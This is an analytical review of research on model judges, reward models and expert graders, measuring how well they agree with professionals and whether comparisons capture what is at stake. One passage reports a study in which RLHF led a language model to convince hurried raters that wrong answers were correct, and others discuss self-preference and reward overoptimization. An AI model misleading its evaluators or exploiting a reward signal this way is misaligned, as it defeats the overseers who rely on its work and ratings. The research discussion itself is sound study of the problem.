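Two judgments score 1 if they match, 0 if they pick opposite winners, and 0.5 if only one is a tie. A grader that called every comparison a tie would therefore score at least 50%.

A larger problem is that experts usually preferred the professional's work. The four OpenAI models' win rates averaged 29%, ranging from 12.5% for GPT-4o to 39.0% for GPT-5. Ignoring ties, a rule that always chose the professional's work would have agreed with experts about 71% of the time on these four models.

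The comparison is indirect because the grader's 65.7% also covers other companies' models, and on Claude Opus 4.1 the rule would have done only a little better than guessing. But the comparison shows that 66% agreement is weak evidence that the grader can tell good work from bad. The same caution applies to the experts' own 70.8%. Both rates were highest for the weakest AI models, whose work was easiest to distinguish from a professional's.

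A statistic that corrects for chance would help. The researchers considered kappa and similar measures less suitable for scores with three ordered levels, but one of them, Krippendorff's alpha, has versions for such scores. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. *Google Earth AI Geospatial Reasoning Agent* (2026) applies it to ratings with the same three values. Three experts rated 69 records of AI systems answering geographic questions, and alpha for pairs of experts was between 0.53 and 0.59. Alpha between a model judge and each expert was between 0.55 and 0.64, so the model agreed with the experts about as well as they agreed with each other. The experts rated each record against a previously agreed reference procedure, so they relied less on their own judgment than in OpenAI's study.

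The 5-point gap between OpenAI's grader and its experts also understates the room for improvement. As with the research reports, where the figures were almost the same, an evaluator could agree with an expert more often than two experts agree with each other.

OpenAI left out 12 of the 220 tasks because the grader often could not grade them or was less likely to do so reliably. The grader had no internet access, could run only Python, lacked some fonts and struggled with sounds other than speech. If it had guessed at random on these tasks, its overall agreement with experts would fall by only about one percentage point.

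The grader was also less reliable on work by OpenAI's more capable models. Better work is harder to grade, but that alone does not explain why the gap between the grader's agreement with experts and the experts' agreement with each other was wider for OpenAI's models than for other companies' models. The researchers cite evidence that AI models favor their own output. Training a new model against a grader built from its predecessor could reinforce that preference.

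### From a trained grader to model judges

The best-known successor is GDPval-AA, a version of the benchmark run by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. It uses model judges instead of a grader trained on experts' comparisons. According to systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*, the company replaced its single judge with a rotating panel of three in June 2026. The judges compare anonymous deliverables, and each AI model receives an Elo rating on a scale where the professionals' work scores about 1000.

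*WorkFactory* (2026) instructs a judge of this kind to consider correctness, completeness, usability and professional quality, to ignore clues about who made the work, and to support each decision with evidence from the files. With this approach, the paper estimates a rating of 1612 for WorkPilot-27B, the strongest model it lists.

A lead of 612 points on the usual Elo scale means winning about 97% of comparisons. If professionals' work is still set at 1000 in the version used, model judges would nearly always prefer WorkPilot-27B's work to a professional's. Human experts preferred the best 2025 model's work to professionals' work, or called a tie, less than half the time. AI models have improved a lot since then, but part of the increase could come from model judges rating AI-written work higher than experts do. New comparisons by experts could separate these two explanations, which Elo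 ratings from model judges can't do.

### Checking work against written requirements

*MKA* (Singh, Yogin and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher agreement using a different method. Its benchmark, from Google DeepMind, has 200 professional tasks that depend on reading drawings, maps, medical scans and other images. For each task, an expert spent three to eight hours gathering the files, producing a reference solution and writing a list of requirements. The lists average 71 requirements, each weighted from 1 to 5. A deliverable's score is the weighted share of requirements it meets.

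The evaluator, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, can look at the finished files and run code to inspect them, for example to check the formulas in a spreadsheet. It doesn't see the files supplied with the task, because each requirement already includes the correct value or property.

To test the judge, three experts graded one deliverable for each of 50 tasks. The judge agreed with an expert on 96.2% of pass-or-fail verdicts, and two experts agreed with each other on 99.8%. The judge and an expert would have agreed on 57.6% by chance, so the judge's kappa was 0.91.

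An invented example shows why narrow requirements raise agreement so much. Suppose two consultants compare two market reports. Report A has an accurate sales forecast but confusing charts, while Report B has clear charts but a forecast that is 8% too high. The consultants might agree on these strengths and flaws and still choose different reports, because one cares more about the forecast and the other about the charts.

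Now suppose a list gives 4 points for a forecast within 5% of a stated figure and 2 points for charts with labeled axes. Both consultants would mark the same requirements as met, and so would a competent machine. Report A would get 4 points out of 6 and Report B would get 2. If the weights were swapped, Report B would win. The consultants still disagree, but whoever wrote the list decided which report wins by choosing the weights.

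Whoever writes the list decides what matters, how much each thing counts and how large an error is acceptable. Much of this is judgment in the economists' terms, and the experts in the MKA study did it before the model judge began. Checking a deliverable against a stated value is closer to inspection than to judgment.

Some of the disagreements between OpenAI's grader and experts were unavoidable, because the experts also disagreed with each other. But on the MKA requirements, experts disagreed with each other only 0.2% of the time, while the judge disagreed with them 3.8% of the time, so almost all of that 3.8% must be the judge's own error.

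The judge failed 2.1% of the requirements that most experts had passed, often because it required exact wording. It passed 7.1% of those that most experts had failed. In some of these cases, it gave credit for a correct number that appeared somewhere in the work even though the final answer was different.

These errors slightly distort the total scores. If a deliverable truly meets a share s of its requirements, the judge will report on average

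0.979 × s + 0.071 × (1 − s)

When the true share s is 66%, the reported share is about 67%. A true difference of 10 points between two AI models would appear as about 9 points if the judge makes errors at the same rate for both. Errors matter more to a user who needs every requirement met, because the judge would get all 71 verdicts right for only about 6% of deliverables if its errors were independent.

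The test covered only requirements with weights of 3 to 5, and the researchers removed some that were easy to pass. They warn that agreement may differ on minor formatting requirements.

### When each expert writes a separate list

*Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues, 2026) tested AI models on 615 questions from business school cases, such as whether a hospital should promote a talented doctor who works badly with others. A language model turned each instructor's solution into a list of equally weighted requirements. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash then graded the models' answers against these lists.

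Three people with experience of grading business cases checked the method on ten answers. For each question, they wrote their own list of requirements before seeing the AI model's answer, graded the answer, and only then saw the automatic list and score. Two people's scores were within 10 points of each other in 14 of 30 pairs (46.7%), and the automatic score was within 10 points of a person's in 12 of 30 (40%). On one answer, the human scores ranged from 0% to 100%.

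The graders in this study agreed with each other far less than the experts in the MKA study, who all graded from the same list. Part of the difference comes from the questions, because a promotion decision is more open to debate than a figure in a spreadsheet. The graders in this study also had different lists, so they disagreed about both what a good answer should contain and whether the answer contained it.

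The automatic scores averaged 6.4 points higher than the human ones, but ten answers are too few to establish how lenient the method is in general. The judge and the people also used different lists of requirements, so the gap could come from easier requirements rather than more lenient judging. It may also arise because the judge checks only what is on its list. As Patel and colleagues point out, an answer loses no points for a false or unsupported statement that no requirement covers.

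Model judges from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI ranked three AI systems in the same order overall, but their rankings on individual questions were identical only 35% of the time.

Model judges can also be much harsher than people. *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (2026) compares seven of them with the teaching assistants who had marked 56 student projects out of 100. All seven gave lower marks on average. Four of them show the range:

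| Model judge | Average difference from teaching assistants, in points | Correlation with their marks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | −48.1 | 0.61 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | −41.2 | 0.74 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −10.2 | 0.69 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −6.3 | 0.46 |

Claude Opus 5.5 ranked the projects most like the teaching assistants did, but its marks were 41 points lower than theirs. Claude Haiku 4.5 came closest to their average mark but was the worst at ranking the projects. So a model can rank projects well and still be unreliable for deciding whether a given project should pass. The models had a slightly different marking scheme and no report on whether the students' code ran, which may partly explain why they marked more harshly.

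### Reward models and model judges on the same legal questions

Most of these evaluators are model judges, so their results show what a capable AI model can do when given instructions, not what it can learn from people's comparisons. *LegalRewardBench* compares model judges with trained reward models more directly by testing both on the same pairs of answers about Chinese law.

| Evaluator | Type | Accuracy | Accuracy when shown a reference answer |
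|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Model judge | 86.9% | 91.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | Model judge | 80.5% | 88.7% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | Reward model | 78.1% | Not reported |
| Qwen3-8B | Model judge | 75.7% | 82.3% |
| Qwen3-8B after training on 39,000 legal comparisons | Reward model | 73.0% | Not reported |

Claude Opus 4.7, the best model judge, was nearly 9 points more accurate than the Skywork reward model, the best of those that give a numerical score. But Claude Opus 4.7 is one of the leading general models of 2026, and the Skywork model has only 8 billion parameters. In a fairer comparison, the Skywork model was 2.5 points more accurate than Qwen3-8B, a general model of the same size and family, working as a judge. That difference is small enough to be partly chance. The results therefore show only that a small reward model can't match a much more capable general model, not that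 learning from comparisons is a worse method.

How the researchers chose pairs may also have favored model judges. They kept only pairs where the human checker agreed with the automatic label, and an AI model had produced many of those labels. This excluded pairs where a lawyer would overrule an AI model, which are the pairs where human comparisons would be most valuable.

Training reward models specifically for law gave mixed results. Qwen3-8B became slightly less accurate than it had been as a model judge, while Qwen2.5-7B, an older and weaker model, improved from 65.8% to 72.6%. GPT-5.2 had labeled the training comparisons, so neither reward model learned directly from lawyers. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026) trained models to prefer legal answers that stick to the supplied evidence, but another AI model had labeled those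 answers too. Their results show how well a model can learn an AI judge's standards, which may differ from a lawyer's.

Reference answers helped Qwen3-8B more than legal training did, raising its accuracy by nearly 7 points. Asking AI models to write their own requirements before judging did not help consistently, and one model's accuracy fell from 80.7% to 71.8%. The researchers suggest that human-written requirements address the specific legal issue, while the models tend to write general ones about clarity and completeness. This fits evidence from the other studies that much of expert judgment is deciding what to check.

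### What a comparison of deliverables leaves out

A comparison records which piece of work is better but not how much the difference matters. Patwardhan and colleagues therefore asked other experts to rate GPT-5's work on tasks where it had lost to the professional. In nearly half of the ratings, the experts judged GPT-5's work acceptable but not as good as the professional's. They judged it bad or catastrophic in about 29%, including roughly 3% for catastrophic failures such as a wrong diagnosis or a recommendation to commit fraud. In the remaining 23%, they thought GPT-5's work was better.

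A grader that learned only from pairwise comparisons would have no direct information about which losses were catastrophic. The researchers also say their estimates of time and money saved exclude the cost of catastrophic mistakes, which can be very high in some fields.

Written requirements can be weighted by severity, but adding up points limits how much one mistake can lower the score. In the MKA benchmark, a typical list has 71 requirements with an average weight of about 2.6, for a total of roughly 187 points. Failing one requirement with the maximum weight of 5 lowers the score by less than 3 percentage points, even if the mistake makes the deliverable unusable. The loss is larger if the mistake causes other requirements to fail too.

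Experts may also give more weight to appearance than a client would. In OpenAI's study, GPT-5 stood out for accuracy and Claude Opus 4.1 for formatting and layout, and Claude did better overall. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) notes that Claude was far behind professionals on plain text, but that over 80% of deliverables were PDFs, spreadsheets and other formatted files. Good presentation is valuable in professional work, but a comparison doesn't separate it from the quality of the analysis.

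Above all, the experts judged the work before anyone used it. They could say whether a sales forecast looked sound, but not whether it turned out to be right. Their severity ratings were also opinions about what would happen if someone used the work. Nobody would notice a mistake that all the experts shared, like the bank officers' mistake about the cost of an offended customer.

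## Does predicting a choice amount to determining a payoff?

Predicting a choice amounts to determining a payoff only under conditions that pairwise comparisons rarely meet. A choice shows which option a person preferred, but usually not how much depended on the choice or how it turned out. This may not matter for routine decisions, because a machine that can predict what a good decision maker would do can do the same.

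### The case that judgment is prediction

Economists often infer what people value from what they choose. The bank in the card payment example may never have written down what it costs to offend an honest customer. But if its officers approve payments with a 12% chance of fraud and decline those with a 14% chance, their cutoff is about 13%. With a fraud loss of 200, this implies that they treat an offended customer as a loss of about 30:

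0.13 × 200 / (1 − 0.13) ≈ 30

Given enough decisions, a machine could find the cutoff and apply it to new payments without anyone stating the 30. On this view, judgment is one more thing a machine can predict, and people still do it only because there are too few examples to learn from.

The calculation works because the bank already knows that a miss costs 200. Without that figure, the bank could infer from the decisions only that a false alarm costs about 15% as much as a miss. Costs of 3,000 and 20,000 would lead to the same decisions as costs of 30 and 200.

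### What the economists say about learned judgment

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb separate judgment from prediction, but they allow that machines might learn judgment. They write in a footnote to *Human Judgment and AI Pricing* (2018) that machines may come to predict the utility function by observing human decisions, and they leave the question for future work.

In their 2019 chapter, Agrawal and colleagues speculate about which judgments machines would take over first. In the most common situations, people already know the best action and can program a machine to take it. In the rarest, nobody can predict the situation well enough to do better than a default action, which a machine can also take. People apply judgment to the cases in between. As prediction improves, people judge more of these cases, which gives others a chance to study their judgments and program them into machines.

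*AIs, predictions and judgment*, a 2018 blog post, quotes a McKinsey article on Agrawal's ideas, in which an AI keeps predicting a person's next action until it is so accurate that "we don't need the human to do it anymore". The same article says that "AI doesn't do judgment". But if a machine correctly predicts what a driver would do, its prediction already includes the driver's judgment.

By 2025 the economists' position had shifted a little. Agrawal and colleagues write that generative AI "provides aspects of both types of judgment", but they still model payoff judgment as a property of the person using the tool. They also argue that full automation requires someone to specify the judgment in advance. Better tools may make full automation less likely, because they raise the value of having a person judge each case.

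Goldfarb goes further in an interview on the Justified Posteriors podcast, *Avi Goldfarb on Prediction Machines, O-Ring Tasks*, saying that machines with enough data can in principle learn to predict judgment, and that people then "move up the stack" to decisions machines can't yet predict. One example is the head of AI at a large healthcare organization, whose job used to be building tools. Now at least 20 people a week try to sell this person a product, and the job is to choose one or two. This requires knowing which decisions colleagues are willing to hand over and who has the power to resist. Goldfarb thinks an AI could do this in principle, but not soon.

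Goldfarb names several limits to learned judgment. There may never be enough data on some decisions, tastes change, and nobody observes what would have happened if the decision maker had acted differently. Andrey Fradkin, one of the hosts, objects that people face the same problem, and Goldfarb agrees.

Goldfarb also describes judgment as deciding what to do about a prediction that might be wrong. Someone who sees umbrellas outside may conclude it is raining and leave the plants unwatered. If the umbrellas belong to protesters, the plants may die. Inferring rain from the umbrellas is prediction, and deciding whether the plants are worth a trip outside to check is judgment. Fradkin suggests that a model may already have this kind of judgment too. If so, it must have learned how bad a dead plant is compared with losing a minute of someone's time.

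In the interview, Goldfarb credits a comment by the economist Andrea Prat for the idea that data can make judgment predictable. But in *Comment on "Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity"*, Prat (2019) takes nearly the opposite view, calling judgment a problem "that cannot be solved through the analysis of big data". Prat's example is university admissions. A machine can learn to predict applicants' grades from the records of past students, but the university cares about its long-term reputation and finances, and nobody knows exactly how grades contribute to them.

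More data would help with part of Prat's problem. A university that had followed its graduates for decades could estimate how grades relate to later achievements and donations. It would still have to decide how much reputation it would give up for money, and it could infer that from past admissions decisions only if the people who made them had known what they were trading.

### Learning payoffs by living with them

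People work out payoffs by thinking in the economists' basic model, but in *Human Judgment and AI Pricing* they learn them from experience. An AI predicts the state perfectly, and a decision maker who takes the risky action may discover what it yields in that state and remember it. Someone who takes the safe default learns nothing about the risky action.

The paper also considers decision makers who learn by trying the risky action. Suppose, as before, that the safe action has a payoff of 5, while the risky one has a payoff of 10 or −2, with even odds in each of two equally likely states. Trying the risky action in an unfamiliar state has an expected payoff of 4, which is 1 less than the safe action's payoff. From then on, the decision maker knows which action is better in that state. Before the experiments, the expected payoff per period from knowing the better action in both states is 7.5.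 If a payoff one period later is worth 90% as much, always choosing the safe action is worth 50 in total and experimenting is worth about 69.

A machine trained on the choices of someone who always plays safe will predict those choices with 100% accuracy and earn 5 per period forever, without learning whether the risky action would have paid 10. If it is trained instead on the choices of someone who has tried the risky action in both states, it will copy choices that already reflect the payoffs, so it can do as well as that person without running any experiments.

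How much a machine can learn about payoffs from people's choices therefore depends on what those people have experienced. It can learn a lot from a bank officer who has seen what happened after thousands of refused payments. A rater who compares two answers about a tax return but never finds out how the tax authority responded is more like the person who always plays safe.

### When a score gap reflects what is at stake

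A Bradley-Terry score gap measures how predictable a choice is, so a typing error can produce a wider gap than a medical question that divides raters.

Under certain conditions the gap does show how much is at stake. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, set out what the usual interpretation assumes. Every answer has a fixed true value, and each rater sees that value with a personal bias. The difference between a rater's biases toward two answers varies from rater to rater, following the same logistic distribution for every request. The gap is then

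score gap = difference in true value / spread of raters' biases

If the spread really is the same everywhere, twice the gap means twice the difference in value. But if raters vary more on some requests than on others, the gap mixes the stakes with the variation. Invented dollar values show how far apart the two can be:

| Comparison | Difference in true value | Spread of biases | Score gap | Share choosing the better version |
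|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter with or without a typing error | 2.30 | 0.50 | 4.6 | 99% |
| Two pieces of medical advice | 10,000 | 25,000 | 0.4 | 60% |

The medical choice matters over 4,000 times as much, but its gap is less than a tenth as large. This pattern is plausible because raters can see a typing error but can only guess what medical advice will do.

For similar requests, the assumption of equal spread may be close enough to true to be useful. Meta's reward models predicted strong preferences much better than weak ones, so people tend to feel strongly about predictable choices. The link fails when people have opposing interests, such as when 60% gain a little from an outcome and 40% lose a lot.

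Prices would give a more direct measure, but people who rate chatbot answers don't face them. Suppose 99% of people choose the clean letter when both versions cost the same, but only half do when the clean one costs 2.30 more. The typical person then values the correction at 2.30, whatever share chose the clean letter at equal prices. This works for any amount of random variation, provided it favors neither version. It also requires people to know what the difference is worth to them, which is hard with medical advice, and richer people can afford to pay more for the same benefit.

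Labels for how strongly a rater prefers an answer are a cheaper substitute. In training, Meta required a wider gap between two answers' scores when a rater had called one significantly better. These labels give the reward model information that choices alone leave out, particularly when nearly all raters choose the same answer but some care much more than others.

But raters usually choose a label by comparing responses to the same request, not by comparing across requests. Someone might call the clean letter "significantly better" than the one with the typing error, and one piece of medical advice "slightly better" than another. A reward model that learned from these labels would still treat the typing error as the more important difference. People also use rating scales differently, so two raters who see the same difference may choose different labels.

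### Comparing answers to different requests

Suppose a clinic uses a chatbot to answer patients' questions, and a doctor has time to check only one of two answers before the clinic sends them. The best available answer to the first question scores 3, and the best available answer to the second scores 1. The doctor can't tell from these scores which answer needs checking, because raters compared only answers to the same question.

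Many economic decisions, like the doctor's, require comparing payoffs in a common unit. A bank with one investigator has to decide which suspicious payment to look into, and a company has to decide whether a better forecast is worth more than a better advertisement.

Sun and colleagues see no theoretical reason to compare only answers to the same request, and argue that comparing across requests would produce better data. Answers to the same request tend to be similar in quality, which makes them hard to tell apart. Quality varies more across requests because some requests get better answers than others.

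In their example, the quality of answers to a request follows a normal distribution, and raters choose correctly more often when two answers differ more in quality. With one combination of rater skill and variation in quality, raters identify the better of two answers to the same request 67.5% of the time. If average quality also varies between requests as much as individual answers vary within one, the difference in quality between answers to different requests has twice the variance. The same formula then gives an accuracy of about 72.5% for comparisons across requests.

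These comparisons would put all the scores on one scale, but what it measured would depend on the question raters were asked. A rater asked whether a limerick is better than an explanation of a tax rule might decide which one does its own job better, which would be little evidence of the stakes. If asked instead which answer would be worse to get wrong, the rater would come closer to judging payoffs but would have to guess the consequences. The theory doesn't settle what the scale measures, because it assumes that every answer already has a true value on a common scale.

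Payoffs also have to be adjustable when circumstances change. If the cost of an offended customer falls from 30 to 15, a bank with a separate estimate of fraud risk can change one number in its cutoff formula, but a bank that trained a model to copy its officers' approvals would have to collect new decisions. Gans recommends keeping preferences separate from predictions when objectives may shift, and building them into the model when people would struggle to apply the right cutoff. A reward model is an extreme case of building them in, since nobody can tell from its scores how much weight it gives to accuracy, tone or length.

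### Approval before the consequences

Even a precise measure of approval would capture only how good an answer seems before anyone has used it. This matters most when a system can improve its ratings by changing how its work looks.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They gave people three to ten minutes to judge whether a language model's output was correct, then compared the verdicts with the known answers. The model answered questions about long passages in one task and wrote computer programs in the other. After the usual training against a reward signal, the model persuaded more people that its outputs were correct without becoming more accurate. The share of wrong outputs that people accepted rose by 24.1 percentage points for the reading questions and 18.3 points for the programs.

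With more time, or a thorough set of tests to run on the programs, people would have caught more of the errors. The result is therefore about approval given in a hurry, and raters make most comparisons of chatbot answers in a hurry. It is weaker evidence about professional work, where experts spend an hour or more on each comparison. The correct answers also already existed when people made their judgments, whereas extra time spent judging a business plan or a course of treatment would not have revealed its outcome.

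Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) address this second problem in *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation). People who rate advice have to guess how it will turn out, and the adviser can influence their guess. For example, a shopping assistant can earn a good rating by assuring a customer that a television has a feature, whether or not it does. The researchers simulated what would happen after the advice and showed evaluators the result before asking for feedback.

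The experiments covered advice on shopping, restaurants and online courses. Assistants trained on feedback given after the simulated outcome served users substantially better than those trained on immediate feedback, including when people evaluated them. A theoretical analysis suggests that simulated outcomes reduce the incentive to mislead even if the AI system generates them from its own model of the world.

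The method suits purchases because their consequences appear quickly and are easy to simulate. A television either has the feature or doesn't, and the customer soon finds out. Simulating what happens ten years after a university admits a student is much harder, and evaluators would be judging an imagined career. The method also preserves the economists' division of labor, in which the machine predicts what will happen and the evaluator then says how good that is.

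Some consequences arise only because a machine has taken over the decision. Prat points out that fraudsters will change their methods in response to a new detection system, and that applicants already pay consultants to learn what admissions offices want. Comparisons collected before the machine takes over can't show how people will respond to it. Prat proposes explicitly modeling what those people want and how they would react, which requires more than additional records of past choices.

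### Low error and bad decisions

Even if a reward model used the right unit and learned from people who knew the consequences, small average errors could still lead to a very bad decision. The average depends mostly on common cases, so it can be small even when the model is badly wrong about a rare case that the decision depends on.

*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2024) proves that if a learned reward's average error is low enough, regret, the payoff lost by not acting in the best way, must also be low. But for any fixed level of error above zero, some realistic sets of test data allow regret to be large. Penalties that keep a system close to its original behavior don't remove the problem.

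A simplified version with a single choice shows why both results hold. Suppose payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and a machine picks the option with the highest estimated payoff. If the option it picks is worse than the best one by an amount L, the machine must have overrated the first or underrated the second, and the two errors must add up to at least L. If every option makes up at least a share d of the test data, those errors add at least d × L to the average error. Therefore

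regret < L whenever average error < d × L

If the rarest option makes up one in a thousand test cases, the average error must be below 0.0001 to guarantee a regret below 0.1. With an average error of 0.001, the machine could give a perfect score to a worthless option that appears once in a thousand cases, and then choose it every time. Most of a language model's possible answers never appear in the test data, so d, the frequency of the rarest option, is effectively zero, and a low average error no longer guarantees low regret.

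This is a worst case, and ordinary errors need not involve the most damaging option. But training and selection favor high scores, so they tend to find errors of this kind, as experiments on overoptimization show.

Accuracy on comparisons gives an even weaker guarantee, because it checks only the order of the options. Sun and colleagues argue that order is enough for the usual purpose, since a reward model that ranks all the answers correctly gives the best one the highest score, whatever the distances between scores. This is true when choosing among finished answers, but not among actions with uncertain results.

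With the earlier payoffs of 10, 5 and −2, an action that yields 10 or −2 with equal probability is worth 4 on average, so a sure 5 is better. If a reward model gives these outcomes scores of 10, 5 and 1, it ranks all three correctly and would be 100% accurate on any set of comparisons between them. But the risky action's average score is 5.5, so a machine that maximizes the average score will take the gamble. Judging payoffs in the economists' sense requires the distances between outcomes as well as their order, because economists multiply each payoff by its probability. The gaps between scores give those distances only if raters' choices vary equally on every comparison.

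A reward model's accuracy only partly predicts how well it will train another system. Malik and colleagues found that scores on RewardBench 2 correlated strongly with results from best-of-n selection. The scores less reliably predicted the results of reinforcement learning, which also depended on whether the reward model and the language model had similar origins.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that even a perfectly accurate reward model can train a language model extremely slowly if it gives nearly the same score to all the answers the language model tends to produce. A less accurate reward model with more widely spread scores can do better. So the best reward model for one language model may be a poor choice for another that writes different answers.

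Suppose a language model gives a good and a bad answer equally often. One reward model always scores the good answer higher, but only by 0.01. A second scores the good answer higher on 90% of requests and the bad answer higher on the rest, always by 2. With a drift penalty of strength 1, ideal training against the first reward model raises the share of good answers from 50% to 50.2%, while training against the second raises it to about 80%. A developer could correct this by multiplying all the first model's scores by 200. But this would work poorly if the gaps were small only among ordinary answers and already wide elsewhere, because it would exaggerate the wide gaps too.

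### Which objections apply to people too?

A person who approves a loan or recommends an operation also acts before knowing the outcome, and a confident presentation can mislead them. Fradkin's point about unseen alternatives applies here too, since a doctor never learns how a patient would have done on the other treatment. People's choices are not always a good standard either, because a machine that only predicted them would reproduce people's mistakes. Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues distinguish what people actually choose from what they would choose using their most considered judgment and all available information, and argue that algorithms could help people get closer to the latter.

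People can also have an excellent record and still make a terrible decision in an unusual case. A manager who picks the most impressive of 64 proposals will tend to overrate it, for the same statistical reason that a reward model overrates the answer it scores highest out of 64. The machine's errors are more dangerous mainly because of scale. Different managers make different mistakes, but a widely used reward model can repeat the same mistake millions of times, and another system may be learning to exploit it.

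In current practice, people learn from experience in a way that reward models don't, but this could change. A doctor who sees a treatment fail can revise a judgment on their own, while a reward model stays the same until developers collect new data and retrain it. If developers recorded outcomes as well as opinions, a model could learn from far more cases than any doctor sees, although the data would still lack the outcomes of alternatives nobody tried.

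The missing unit and the arbitrary zero come from learning from pairwise comparisons within a request. A nurse can say that a missed heart attack is worse than a misspelled letter without putting a number on either. A general language model can rank them the same way, having learned to do so from other text. For such a model, the objection about units is replaced by the question of whether it ranks stakes correctly, which comparisons of chatbot answers don't test.

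When people come to care more about privacy than convenience, their new choices reflect the change, but a model trained on their old choices is out of date. Goldfarb argues that as long as machines are meant to serve people, people will have to say what they want. A model might predict such a change before anyone noticed it, but the way to check the prediction would be to ask the people concerned. If they disagreed after thinking it over, the prediction would be wrong.
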